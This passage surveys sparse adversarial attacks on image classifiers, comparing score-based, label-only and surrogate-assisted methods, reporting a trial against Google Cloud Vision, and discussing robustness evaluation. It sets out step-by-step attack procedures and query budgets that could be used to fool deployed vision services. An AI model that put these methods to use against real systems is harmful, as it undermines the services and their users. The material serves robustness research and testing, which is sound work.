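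The usual assumptions of a score-based attack hold almost exactly here. No remote server counts the queries, and the attacker can repeat them as quickly as the hardware allows. But the enclave guarantees only that the weights stay hidden. The company that wrote the software decides what it outputs, and could release just a label. The attacker is also less of an outsider than the argument suggests, since they possess the machine.

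The score-only setting fits general multimodal models less well, because they take pictures and reply in text, with no fixed list of classes. Asked what a photograph shows, such a model might answer "a tabby cat on a sofa", with no score for "cat" or "dog". OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores together with a generated reply, but those come from a separate model and measure harmful content, so an attacker can't use them to tell whether the general model is close to answering "dog".

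A provider could expose usable scores by disclosing the probabilities of the words the model might generate. The attacker would ask for a one-word answer and treat the probability of "dog" as a class score. Without those probabilities, the attacker has only the text, which is closer to the label-only setting. The attacker could ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but the model would generate that number as text, and it might not reflect small changes in the underlying probabilities.

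### The trial on Google Cloud Vision

Researchers attacked commercial services with dense changes before anyone tried sparse ones. By 2018 they had fooled classifiers hosted by Clarifai. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2018 and 2019, that attacked Google Cloud Vision, and note that the 2018 study showed only one successful example.

Vo and colleagues then ran targeted attacks on the same service with BruSLeAttack and Sparse-RS. They used ten pictures, with a limit of 5,000 queries and 0.5% of the pixels for each picture, or about 250 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. (Captions in the paper's appendix give 0.05%, but the main text shows the calculation with 250 pixels.)

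Google returned partial lists of labels that varied in length, and the scores were not probabilities, so the attack used the gap between the top label's score and the target's as its loss. If "car" scores 0.95 and the target, "window", scores 0.70, the loss is 0.25, and the attacker keeps any change that narrows the gap. The attacker doesn't need to know how Google calculates the scores.

| Original label | Label reached by BruSLeAttack | Queries, BruSLeAttack | Queries, Sparse-RS |
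|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Window | 1,800 | 4,660 |
| Flower | Yellow pepper | 99 | 211 |
| Fire truck | Window | 328 | 395 |
| Vehicle | Window | 1,830 | 3,300 |
| Mushroom | Landscape | 490 | failed |
| Reflex camera | Circle | 3,800 | failed |
| Yellow lady's slipper | Flowering plant | 899 | 988 |
| Watch | Jewellery | 2,900 | failed |
| Building | Gas | 983 | failed |
| Stop sign | "Material P" (as printed) | 2,770 | failed |

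BruSLeAttack succeeded on all ten pictures. The paper's main text lists four failures for Sparse-RS (the mushroom, camera, watch and building), but the detailed results show that it also had not succeeded on the stop sign after more than 5,000 queries. On the five pictures where both attacks succeeded, BruSLeAttack used about half as many queries in total.

Vo and colleagues had no access to Google's model, but the partial list of unexplained scores that its commercial service gave outsiders was enough for a sparse attack to work. The trial directly supports the realism argument, which no experiment on a researcher's own copy of a network could have done.

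But ten pictures are too few to estimate the success rate well. Even if they were a random sample, an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed on all ten about once in 20 trials. There is stronger evidence that BruSLeAttack is faster than Sparse-RS, because BruSLeAttack needed fewer queries on every picture. If the two attacks were equally fast, that would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 trials.

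Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. A yellow lady's slipper is an orchid, so "flowering plant" correctly describes it. "Jewellery" is close to correct for a watch. A car has windows, and "window" may well have been on Google's list before the attack began. Moving a label from fifth place to first is much easier than making a classifier classify a minibus as a warplane, which Vo and colleagues did on their own networks.

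The failures of Sparse-RS need a similar correction. For the camera, watch, building and stop sign, the detailed results list the outcomes as "gas", "font", "fixture" and "font". These appear to be the top labels when the queries ran out, since the entry for the mushroom is still "mushroom". If so, in four of its five failures Sparse-RS changed the top label to a wrong one but missed the chosen target. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer would have counted those four as successes.

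Vo and colleagues published these results in 2024. Google still returns label scores between 0 and 1, so an attacker today would get the same kind of feedback, but the model may have changed since. Repeating the ten attacks would show whether it is now harder to fool.

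## The case that real attackers see less, or bring more

Critics of the score-only setting can object that it gives the attacker too much information. Commercial labelling services return scores, but many other systems reveal only a decision, such as a face-recognition door lock that either opens or stays shut. Critics can also object that the setting gives the attacker too few resources, because it forbids downloading a pretrained classifier or collecting photographs, which almost anyone can do.

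A realistic attacker may well have poor feedback and good resources, so both objections can hold at once.

### Attacking with labels alone

In a label-only sparse attack, the attacker starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, then restores the original pixels for as long as the wrong label holds.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, who later built BruSLeAttack, introduced a label-only attack called SparseEvo in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (2022). In one example, the attacker wants the classifier to call a traffic light a street sign. The attacker starts with a photograph from the "street sign" class and copies pixels from the traffic-light picture into it until only 78 of the 50,176 pixels are left from the starting photograph. Those pixels keep the photograph's colours, so the attacker never has to search for colours.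 For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be the original image covered in noise, and random black and white specks worked best.

An older attack, Pointwise, restores one randomly chosen channel value per query, which is far too slow for a targeted attack on an ImageNet picture. Even if every restoration succeeded, 20,000 queries would restore only 13.3% of the 150,528 values. A pixel counts as unchanged only when all three of its channel values are restored, and the chance of that is about 0.133³, or 0.24%. About 99.76% of the pixels would therefore still be changed, which matches the 99.75% that Vo and colleagues measured in the median attack after 20,000 queries.

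SparseEvo restores many whole pixels at a time. It keeps a population of ten candidates, each a list of the pixels that still come from the starting image, and runs as follows on an ImageNet picture:

1. Make each of the ten candidates by restoring about 200 random pixels, and try again if the wrong label is lost.
2. Pick the best candidate and two others. Mix the two others at random, pixel by pixel.
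3. Copy the best candidate and restore every pixel that is restored in the mixture.
4. Restore a few more at random, which in a targeted attack means 0.1% of the pixels still changed.
5. Submit the result. If the label holds and the image is closer to the original than the worst candidate is, replace the worst candidate with it.

"Closer" here means a smaller straight-line distance between the images, not fewer changed pixels. Steps 3 and 4 can only restore pixels, so once the best candidate has lost a foreign pixel, no later best candidate can regain it. Sparse-RS can use a later swap to bring back a pixel it dropped too early.

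In a test on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, the average share of pixels still changed fell from 76% after 500 queries to 46% after 2,000, 8% after 8,000 and 1% after 16,000. Vo and colleagues also improved Pointwise by letting it restore several values per query, but its best version still had 35% of pixels changed after 20,000 queries. They also adapted a dense label-only attack by keeping only some of the pixels it changed. On CIFAR-10, the share of pixels changed by the adapted attack never fell below about 82%, because each round of the dense attack changes the whole image again.

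Untargeted attacks needed far fewer queries than targeted ones. On a ResNet-50, the median untargeted attack changed about 40 pixels after 2,000 queries. The median targeted attack changed about 2,560 pixels after 10,000 queries and about 380 pixels after 20,000.

### Choosing what to restore next

RLGPA, the label-only attack that Zhou and colleagues published in November 2026, varies how many changed values it restores at once. Large groups work well at first, when most of the changes are unnecessary. Later, a large group usually includes a change the attack needs, so restoring the group loses the adversarial label.

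The standard group is 0.2% of the values still changed. With 150,000 changed values, that is 300 at a time, and with 2,000 it is four. The attack can also use groups twice or half that size, and it orders its tests in one of three ways:

- It can start with the values that differ least from the original.
- It can form random groups and start with those that differ most on average.
- It can use a memory of earlier tests and start with the groups whose values have the best record.

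The memory gives each value the score (a + 1)/(a + r + 2), where a counts the accepted restorations that included it and r counts the rejected ones. An accepted restoration removes the value from the search, so a is zero for every value that remains, and the score reduces to 1/(r + 2). A value with no rejected restorations scores 1/2, and one with three scores 1/5. The attack therefore puts off values that have been in more rejected restorations.

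A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses among seven combinations of group size and ordering. It chooses again after at most 32 tests, and the attack forms new groups from whatever is still changed. The network's inputs are the attack's progress, recent successes and remaining budget, but not the picture.

| Targeted attack, limit on changes | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
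|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 1,000 | 90.0% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2,000 | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), 1% | 10,000 | 20.0% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), 1% | 20,000 | 71.5% | 88.5% |

RLGPA has the higher success rate in three of the four rows, but it loses badly on CIFAR-10 with the smaller query budget. Its lead on ImageNet also depends on whether changes are counted in channel values or pixels. After 20,000 queries, the median RLGPA attack had changed about 512 channel values, while SparseEvo had changed about 351 whole pixels, or 1,054 channel values. RLGPA's 512 values could lie in anywhere from 171 to 512 pixels, so SparseEvo might have come out ahead under a pixel budget.

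RLGPA also uses information from outside the image under attack, because its network keeps learning from one image to the next. In a CIFAR-10 test with a 1% limit, it succeeded on 59% of images. Resetting the network before each image reduced success to 21%. But an attacker with a single image could skip the learning and use the memory ordering with standard groups throughout. This succeeded on 57% of images, which was not a statistically significant difference from 59%. The useful part of the method seems to be the memory and the regrouping.

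### When the system returns a short list

For an untargeted attack, a short list of top scores is usually enough. Even the top score alone works, since it belongs to the true class until the attack succeeds.

In a targeted attack, the target class is usually missing from the list at first. Ilyas and colleagues solved this in 2018 with their partial-information attack. According to *SoK*, the attacker starts from a photograph of the target class, so the class's score is visible from the first query. The attacker estimates a gradient from the scores and uses it to strengthen the target class. Once the loss passes a set threshold, the attacker moves the image closer to the original and repeats the process, always keeping the target on the list.

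In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues found no other attack designed for short lists, so they built one by adapting Square Attack to start from a target-class photograph in the same way. The attack worked even worse with the fixed threshold, so they replaced that threshold with one that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten rounds in a row bring the image no closer to the original.

They then compared three targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries. The original partial-information attack and the adapted Square Attack received the top label and its score, while SignFlip received only the label. The adapted attack clearly beat the original one as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip beat the adapted attack at most query counts despite having less information.

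This result means that existing attacks use the score badly, not that the score is worthless, since an attacker who sees it can always ignore it and run SignFlip. All three attacks make dense changes, so the result may not carry over to sparse ones. A sparse attack could restore pixels as SparseEvo does and use the target class's score to check how close the image is to losing the target label. SparseEvo can't check this until the label changes.

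*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker sees every class's probability, so it does not solve this problem. It describes a "top-K" attack because the goal is to replace all of the classifier's K highest predictions. The changes it makes to the image are also dense.

When a service returns several labels, an attacker may need to change more than the top one. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries and the same limit on the size of the change, the success rate fell from 94.6% when the true class had to leave first place to 72.3% when it had to leave the top four. The drop was larger for targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, which succeeded on 92.2% of images when the attacker chose one label and 39.2% when the attacker chose all of the top four.

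The untargeted version may need less information than Reza and colleagues assume. Its loss compares the true class with the K-th highest of the other classes. Until the attack succeeds, the true class is among the top K, so the class it is compared with ranks K + 1 overall. A list of ten labels would therefore be enough to guide an attack on the top nine.

### How much the scores are worth

Suya and colleagues report that in dense targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the best label-only method succeeds about 20% of the time, while methods that use all the scores almost always succeed.

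For sparse attacks, the evidence comes from separate papers. With 500 pixels and 10,000 queries, BruSLeAttack made a ResNet-50 predict the chosen class on 97.7% of images. Zhou and colleagues gave SparseEvo twice as many queries and about the same number of pixels, and it succeeded on 71.5% of images. The next table uses a tighter limit on changes and adds a vision transformer.

| Attack | Feedback | Queries | Changes allowed | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
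|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BruSLeAttack | scores | 10,000 | 200 pixels | 82.7% | 49.0% |
| SparseEvo | label | 10,000 | about 250 pixels | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| SparseEvo | label | 20,000 | about 250 pixels | 29.0% | 15.5% |
| RLGPA | label | 10,000 | about 750 channel values | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| RLGPA | label | 20,000 | about 750 channel values | 75.5% | 73.0% |

On the ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack did better than either label-only attack, with half the queries and probably fewer pixels. The transformer results are less clear, because RLGPA equalled BruSLeAttack with 10,000 queries but may have spread its 750 channel values over far more than 200 pixels. The papers also used different images, so small differences in this table mean little, but SparseEvo's deficit on the ResNet-50 is too large to be explained by the choice of images.

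Scores seem to matter less in untargeted attacks. With 5,000 queries and about 100 changed pixels, SparseEvo, which uses only the predicted label, caused a ResNet-50 to misclassify 83% of images and a transformer to misclassify 65%. BruSLeAttack, which uses scores, fooled both networks on more than 92% of images under similar limits.

The first criticism is therefore right that success rates measured with scores are a poor guide to how well attacks work on a system that returns only labels, especially targeted attacks with a few thousand queries. But such a system is still not safe from sparse attacks, because an attacker with enough queries can often succeed using only the label.

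A label-only attacker sees less than a score-based one, but may also need more to start with. A targeted attack with SparseEvo or RLGPA needs a starting photograph of the target class, whereas a score-based attacker can start from random colours. Such a photograph is easy to find if the class is "street sign", but much harder to find if the system is a face-recognition lock and the target class is its owner.

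### Bringing a similar model

The second criticism is that real attackers can use models other than the target. Someone who wants to fool an ImageNet classifier can download several others for free and use them as surrogates in a transfer attack.

Suya and colleagues show how well this can work. They used four downloaded networks as surrogates to attack different networks trained on the same data, with dense changes of up to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Earlier papers usually stopped such attacks after a fixed number of iterations, often 40 for targeted ones. When Suya and colleagues ran them longer, the success rate of one targeted attack on a DenseNet rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, with no queries to guide it.

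However, the attacker can't easily tell when to stop without querying the target. The images fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before they reliably fooled the target. Against one adversarially trained network (trained on attacked images to make it more robust), success peaked after about ten steps, before the loss on the surrogates had settled.

Hybrid attacks use both sources of information. In the simplest version, the attacker builds an image on the surrogates and submits it. If it works, the attack ends after one query, and if not, the attacker continues with an ordinary score-based search. Suya and colleagues tried this with Square Attack and four surrogates. Square Attack alone needed 2,317 queries on average, while the hybrid needed 117, and both succeeded every time. If the images that failed to transfer were no harder than the rest, only about one in 20 needed the search.

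This is the best evidence for the second criticism. An attacker who had good surrogates but didn't use them would have needed 20 times as many queries. The evidence comes from dense attacks, though, and surrogates have so far helped sparse attacks much less.

### GreedyPixel: a surrogate that sets the order

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, use a surrogate only to decide which pixels to try first. The attack computes the gradient of the margin loss on the surrogate and adds up its absolute values over the three channels of each pixel. It then sorts the pixels by this total and takes them in turn:

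1. Raise or lower each of the pixel's three channels by a fixed amount, which gives eight combinations.
2. Submit all eight to the target and compute the margin loss for each.
3. Keep the best one if it improves on the current loss. Otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
4. Stop if the target gets the image wrong. If not, go on to the next pixel.

Unlike CornerSearch, which ranks pixels by their effect on the original image, GreedyPixel tests each pixel on the image with all earlier changes included, so its measurements stay current. If the surrogate puts the pixels in the wrong order, the attack can waste queries, but the loss can't get worse, because GreedyPixel uses the target's scores to choose which changes to keep.

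At eight queries per pixel, a budget of 20,000 covers 2,500 pixels, about 5% of an ImageNet image, so the order in which pixels are tried should matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues measured how much it matters by attacking a ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries and changes of at most four steps per channel.

| Source of the pixel order | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 7,826 | 86.1% |
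| ConvNeXt | 13,152 | 60.0% |
| Swin | 13,242 | 59.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 13,563 | 57.6% |
| Random order | 14,149 | 54.9% |

The best surrogate saved 7% of the queries and raised the success rate by about five points, while a perfect ordering would have raised it by 31 points. On CIFAR-10, every version of the attack succeeded on all images, and the surrogates reduced the average number of queries from 2,220 to about 2,000. These surrogates had the same classes as the target, so an attacker facing a less familiar system should expect smaller gains.

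The difference from the hybrid Square Attack probably arises because GreedyPixel takes only a ranking from the surrogate and still has to find every change by querying the target. The hybrid starts with a complete adversarial image from the surrogate, which often fools the target immediately.

Pure transfer did even worse in the same experiments. With one adversarially trained ConvNeXt as the surrogate, three transfer attacks fooled the ResNet-50 on 8.0% to 19.5% of images. One of them, DeCoWA, reached 94.9% when the surrogate and the target were the same network, so the attack itself worked. Compared with the 80% that Suya and colleagues obtained, the low rates against the ResNet-50 show how much transfer success depends on the choice of surrogates and the permitted size of the changes.

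Wang and colleagues also tried GreedyPixel on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, with 400 queries per picture, enough to test 50 pixels. In the examples they show, the correct label's score fell considerably, sometimes to zero. They give no success rate for these trials.

### Sparse changes that transfer

A transfer attack needs no feedback from the target model, so it would answer both criticisms if it worked with few pixels. But gradient-based sparse attacks don't transfer well. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* tested several that were built on a ResNet-50 and changed roughly 10% of the pixels. They fooled the ResNet-50 on almost every image, but the best had an average success rate of 20.3% on five other convolutional networks and 6.9% on five transformers.

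Sparse generators, which produce a mask of pixels for each image and a change for each pixel in the mask, do better. The attacker trains the generator on many images against the surrogate, so the changes have to work in general and not just on one image. GPG, a 2026 attack by Jiang and colleagues, also trains the generator to make changes that resemble those a white-box attack makes for each class.

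The training loss has two parts:

L = L_adv + λ · L_spa

The first part falls as the surrogate makes more mistakes, and the second falls as the mask gets smaller. The weight λ controls the balance between them, but nobody knows in advance how many pixels a given λ will produce. The November 2026 method therefore adjusts λ during training. After each pass through the images, it compares the average share of changed pixels, ρ, with the target share, ρ*:

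e = (ρ − ρ*) / ρ*

If the target is 10% and the generator changes 15%, e is 0.5, which pushes λ up. If the generator changes only 5%, e is −0.5, which pushes λ down. Part of each adjustment carries over to the next.

With this control, GPG changed 10.8% of the pixels, and its average success rose from 33.0% to 42.1% on the five convolutional networks and from 9.1% to 13.5% on the transformers. Success varied widely between networks. GPG fooled Wide ResNet-50, a close relative of the surrogate, on 73.8% of images, but Inception-v3 on only 13.5%.

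These percentages also rely on an average pixel count, so difficult images may exceed that average. When the researchers applied a 10% limit to every image, the best generator succeeded on an average of 15.7% of images across all ten networks.

Ten per cent of an ImageNet picture is about 5,000 pixels, 100 times the 50 that Sparse-RS changes. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the generators could move each channel by only ten steps, while Sparse-RS can use any colour. Even so, these results don't suggest that an attacker can reliably fool an unfamiliar classifier with a few dozen pixels and no queries.

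### When no similar model exists

Most of these surrogates shared the target's classes and usually its training data, because researchers tend to attack one ImageNet network with another. A real attacker may not have such a surrogate. For example, a factory might train its own classifier to sort welds into sound ones and several kinds of faulty ones, classes that no public model has. An attacker could still use a general model to disturb the picture's visual features, but would have no direct way to target the "sound weld" class.

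Transfer attacks lose much of their success in such cases. According to *SoK*, the most realistic attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, but the paper found very little research on that situation. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, whose attacker needs only loosely related images and models, provides some evidence that partial matches can still reduce the number of queries.

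An attacker without a good surrogate could try to copy the target by querying it. According to *SoK*, one method that needs no training data uses at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. That is enough for 400 score-based attacks of 10,000 queries each, so copying makes sense only for someone who plans to attack the same system many times.

A score-only result doesn't depend on any of this. Sparse-RS fooled a VGG network on 97.6% of images by changing 50 pixels, without using a surrogate. An attacker who has a surrogate can ignore it and run the same attack, so 97.6% is a minimum for anyone with the same scores and query budget. The second criticism shows that an attacker with a surrogate may need fewer queries, which would reduce the cost and the risk of being noticed, but it doesn't reduce the measured danger.

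### What a fair comparison requires

Many published rankings compare attackers with different resources. ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from surrogate models, needed 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, run without surrogates, needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates, it needed 117 queries.

GreedyPixel's comparison with BruSLeAttack has a similar problem. With no limit on colour, GreedyPixel fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images with an average of 980 queries, while BruSLeAttack fooled it on 98.0% with 913. But BruSLeAttack could change only 50 pixels, whereas GreedyPixel had no pixel limit and, at eight queries per pixel, tried about 122 in an average attack. GreedyPixel also used a surrogate model. Because of these differences, the success rates don't show which attack searches better.

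Starting images matter as well. SparseEvo's original paper reports that the median untargeted ImageNet attack still changed 0.08% of the pixels after 2,000 queries. When Zhou and colleagues reran it, they got 0.26%. Their targeted result after 20,000 queries was closer to the original, at 0.70% against 0.76%. Targeted attacks start from photographs and untargeted ones from noise, so a difference in the noise may explain the untargeted gap, though the attacked images also differed.

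Easy tests can hide all these differences. In one untargeted experiment in *SoK*, Square Attack's first random change fooled the network on about 35% of images, before the attack had used any feedback, so results on those images don't measure the value of scores. Tests with targeted attacks, small pixel budgets or adversarially trained networks separate the methods much better.

To measure how much scores help a sparse attacker, researchers could run BruSLeAttack and RLGPA on the same pictures and networks, with the same query limit and with changes counted in pixels. Both could start from the same photograph of the target class, because BruSLeAttack can take its colours from a photograph instead of a random image. RLGPA would have to start each picture with an untrained network or use a fixed rule. Feedback would then be the only difference in what the attackers were given. A second run,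 with the same surrogate available to both, would show how much of the advantage of scores remains when the attacker has their own model.

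## The case that the setting is best used to test robustness

The owner of a classifier may want to know how often a few altered pixels could make it fail, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attack searches for failures deliberately, so it gives a much better idea of the worst case.

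The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack fools it on 60 of those, its robust accuracy is 30%. A lower figure means a stronger attack, and a tester wants the strongest one available. The classifier's owner has the weights and could compute gradients. The argument for also running a score-only attack is that gradients can be misleading.

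### When gradients mislead

A classifier masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this. The defence can include a step that has no usable derivative, add randomness that changes the gradient each time it is computed, or chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

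One defence that Athalye and colleagues studied replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten bits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The defence's designers built an attack to get around this, but a CIFAR-10 network with the encoding still classified 50% of images correctly when every value could change by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding instead, and accuracy fell to 0%. The encoding had made adversarial examples harder to find with one kind of search, but hadn't removed any. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on this effect, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partly.

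Sparse-RS doesn't compute gradients, so missing or misleading gradients can't misdirect its search, though noisy or coarsely rounded scores still could.

A score-only attack can therefore reveal masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that black-box attacks are a subset of white-box attacks, since an attacker with the weights can also read the scores. The best white-box attack should therefore do at least as well as any score-only attack. If a score-only attack beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack is failing somehow.

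### Why a pixel limit hampers gradient attacks

In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested sparse attacks on two ordinary ImageNet networks. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, caused errors on 98.2% and 95.8% of images, while PGD₀, which uses true gradients, caused errors on 87.0% and 81.2%. They also compared Sparse-RS with seven other white-box attacks that limit the number of changed channel values rather than pixels. Under that limit, Sparse-RS reached 92.8% and 88.8%, and the best white-box attack reached 89.6% and 87.2%. At the time, the most accurate test of sparse robustness seemed not to need gradients.

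Nobody had added a defence to these networks, so deliberate masking can't be the explanation. The pixel limit itself hinders gradient methods. If an attacker may change only one pixel, they can recolour pixel A or pixel B, but they can't change both halfway. A gradient method moves in small steps, so it has no permitted path from recolouring A to recolouring B.

PGD₀ handles this by stepping first and enforcing the limit afterwards, when it keeps only the k pixels with the largest "gain". In the formula that Croce and Hein give, the gain of a pixel whose new value is valid is simply its squared distance from the original colour:

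φᵢ = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

Suppose pixel A has already changed by 0.6 in one channel, and the next step changes it by another 0.05 and changes B by 0.2. A's gain is 0.65², or about 0.42, while B's is only 0.04, so the attack keeps A and restores B. B then starts from zero again in the next round. With small steps, B never accumulates enough change to replace A, even if B is the better pixel.

Larger steps would let B in, but then the attack has to trust the gradient's prediction about a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the paper that introduced GRS, gives a bound on how wrong that prediction can be. If g is the gradient at one pixel, v the change to its colour and Δm the resulting change in the margin, then

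|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2

Here C is the number of channels, usually 3, and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel changes colour. A dense attack can make this error small by taking tiny steps. A sparse attack usually moves a pixel most of the way across the colour range, so the error may be larger than the predicted effect.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also measured the problem on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. According to the gradient, changing one of the most promising 0.1% of unchanged pixels would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but it actually raised the margin by 0.020.

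Results for patches support this explanation. Once a patch has a position, its colours can change gradually without breaking any limit on the number of pixels. Gradient-based patch attacks outperformed score-only ones even in 2022. When Croce and colleagues tested targeted attacks with patches of 40 by 40 pixels, the white-box attack LOAP succeeded on 99.4% and 94.8% of images, while their score-only Patch-RS succeeded on 72.7% and 55.6%.

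### Better gradient attacks, and an ensemble

Sparse-RS led in 2022 partly because the attacks it was compared with were weak. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes a gradient attack that avoids much of the trouble with PGD₀. It gives every pixel a continuous selection score and changes only the k pixels with the highest scores. The score of a pixel outside this set can therefore rise over many steps before the pixel replaces one inside it. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the set stays the same for three steps in a row, it draws new scores at random.

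The attack has two versions, neither of which is better on every network. One updates the colours of only the selected pixels, while the other also prepares colours for pixels that it might select later.

Zhong and Liu combined both versions with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations. Sparse-RS runs last, and only on images that the two gradient attacks failed to break. An image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) called the ensemble the most powerful sparse attack.

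The value of including Sparse-RS is clearest on networks trained to resist gradient attacks. Zhong and Liu tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on images perturbed by PGD₀. Its robust accuracy was 56.0% against PGD₀ with 20 pixels, but only 2.9% against Sparse-RS. An owner who had tested the network only with the attack used in training would have wrongly thought it fairly robust.

Sparse PGD has the same weakness on networks trained against it. On two such CIFAR-10 networks, sAT (trained with standard adversarial training) and sTRADES (trained with a variant), it leaves 75% to 84% of images unbroken, compared with 35% to 61% for Sparse-RS. On XCiT, an ImageNet transformer, sparse PGD is the stronger attack. With 50 changed pixels, its better version leaves 30.5% of images unbroken, compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

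Sparse-RS may beat a gradient attack just because the gradient attack handles the pixel limit badly, so a win doesn't by itself show that the network masks its gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* checks for masking more directly by comparing the predicted effect of adding a pixel with the true effect. On nine public CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the two was weak but positive, from 0.10 to 0.28. On sAT and sTRADES it was −0.29 and −0.13, so the gradients of those two networks pointed the wrong way.

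Another gradient attack did better than Sparse-RS on ImageNet. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Each term is close to 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one, so the attack can reduce the total by following gradients. With a budget of 100 changed channel values, it fooled four ImageNet networks on 78.8% to 99.7% of images, against 45.9% to 89.3% for Sparse-RS. But Sparse-RS had only 2,000 queries, and Cinà and colleagues say it isn't a direct competitor because it doesn't use gradients.

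The comparison also depends on whether one counts changed pixels or changed channel values. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counted whole pixels and gave σ-zero and Sparse-RS 10,000 steps each. σ-zero beat Sparse-RS on four of five ImageNet networks but lost on all nine public CIFAR-10 networks. σ-zero is designed to change few channel values, which may be spread over many pixels.

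### GRS: gradients suggest, scores decide

GRS puts gradients into a random search. Like Sparse-RS, it starts with k random pixels and swaps some of them in each round:

1. Compute the gradient at the best image so far.
2. For each unchanged pixel, predict how much the margin would fall if the pixel took its best extreme colour. For each changed pixel, estimate how much it is contributing now.
3. Draw the pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for high predictions.
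4. Draw the same number to remove, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
5. Set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient favours.
6. Run the classifier on the result and keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.

If a swap fails, the attack doesn't try any of its pixels again until another swap succeeds or too few untried pixels remain.

The strength of each preference depends on a "temperature" T. A pixel's chance of selection is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its prediction exceeds the average. GRS uses T = 4 for additions, so a pixel one standard deviation above average is about 1.3 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. For removals, T is 1 and the factor is about 2.7. The preference is stronger for removals because their predictions are more reliable. On four adversarially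 trained ImageNet networks, predictions for removals had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effects, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for additions.

Step 6 protects the search when the gradient is wrong, because a bad suggestion wastes only one round. Sparse PGD, by contrast, moves to each new candidate even when it is no improvement.

The main evaluation covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. On 17 of them, GRS was at least as strong as the best single member of Sparse-AutoAttack and at most one percentage point weaker than the whole ensemble. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight settings, significantly weaker on one, and about level on the other nine. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the settings.

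| Network | Changed pixels | Sparse PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against l2 attacks | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

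The ResNet-18 is the one setting where GRS was significantly weaker than the ensemble.

GRS also needs less compute. If computing a gradient takes as much compute as classifying two images, 10,000 steps of GRS are equivalent to 30,000 classifications, while the ensemble can need the equivalent of 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while the three members of the ensemble, run in full, took 527 to 699 seconds.

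On sTRADES, GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points even though the gradient's rankings are misleading there, and this remains unexplained. Removing the gradient from either the choice of pixels or the choice of colours weakened the attack.

### What the owner should run

An owner who has the weights should use gradients as well as scores, because a score-only test can miss weaknesses. With 100 changed pixels, XCiT has a robust accuracy of 34.0% under Sparse-RS alone, 14.7% under Sparse-AutoAttack, and 11.7% if every image broken by either Sparse-AutoAttack or GRS counts as a failure. Sparse-RS alone therefore makes the network look almost three times as robust as it is under the combined attacks. Relying on gradients alone would be just as risky for sAT, which has a robust accuracy of 75% under sparse PGD but 35% under Sparse-RS.

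Carlini and colleagues say that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the other way round. The first claim holds only if the white-box evaluation includes everything a person with the weights could do, including reading the scores.

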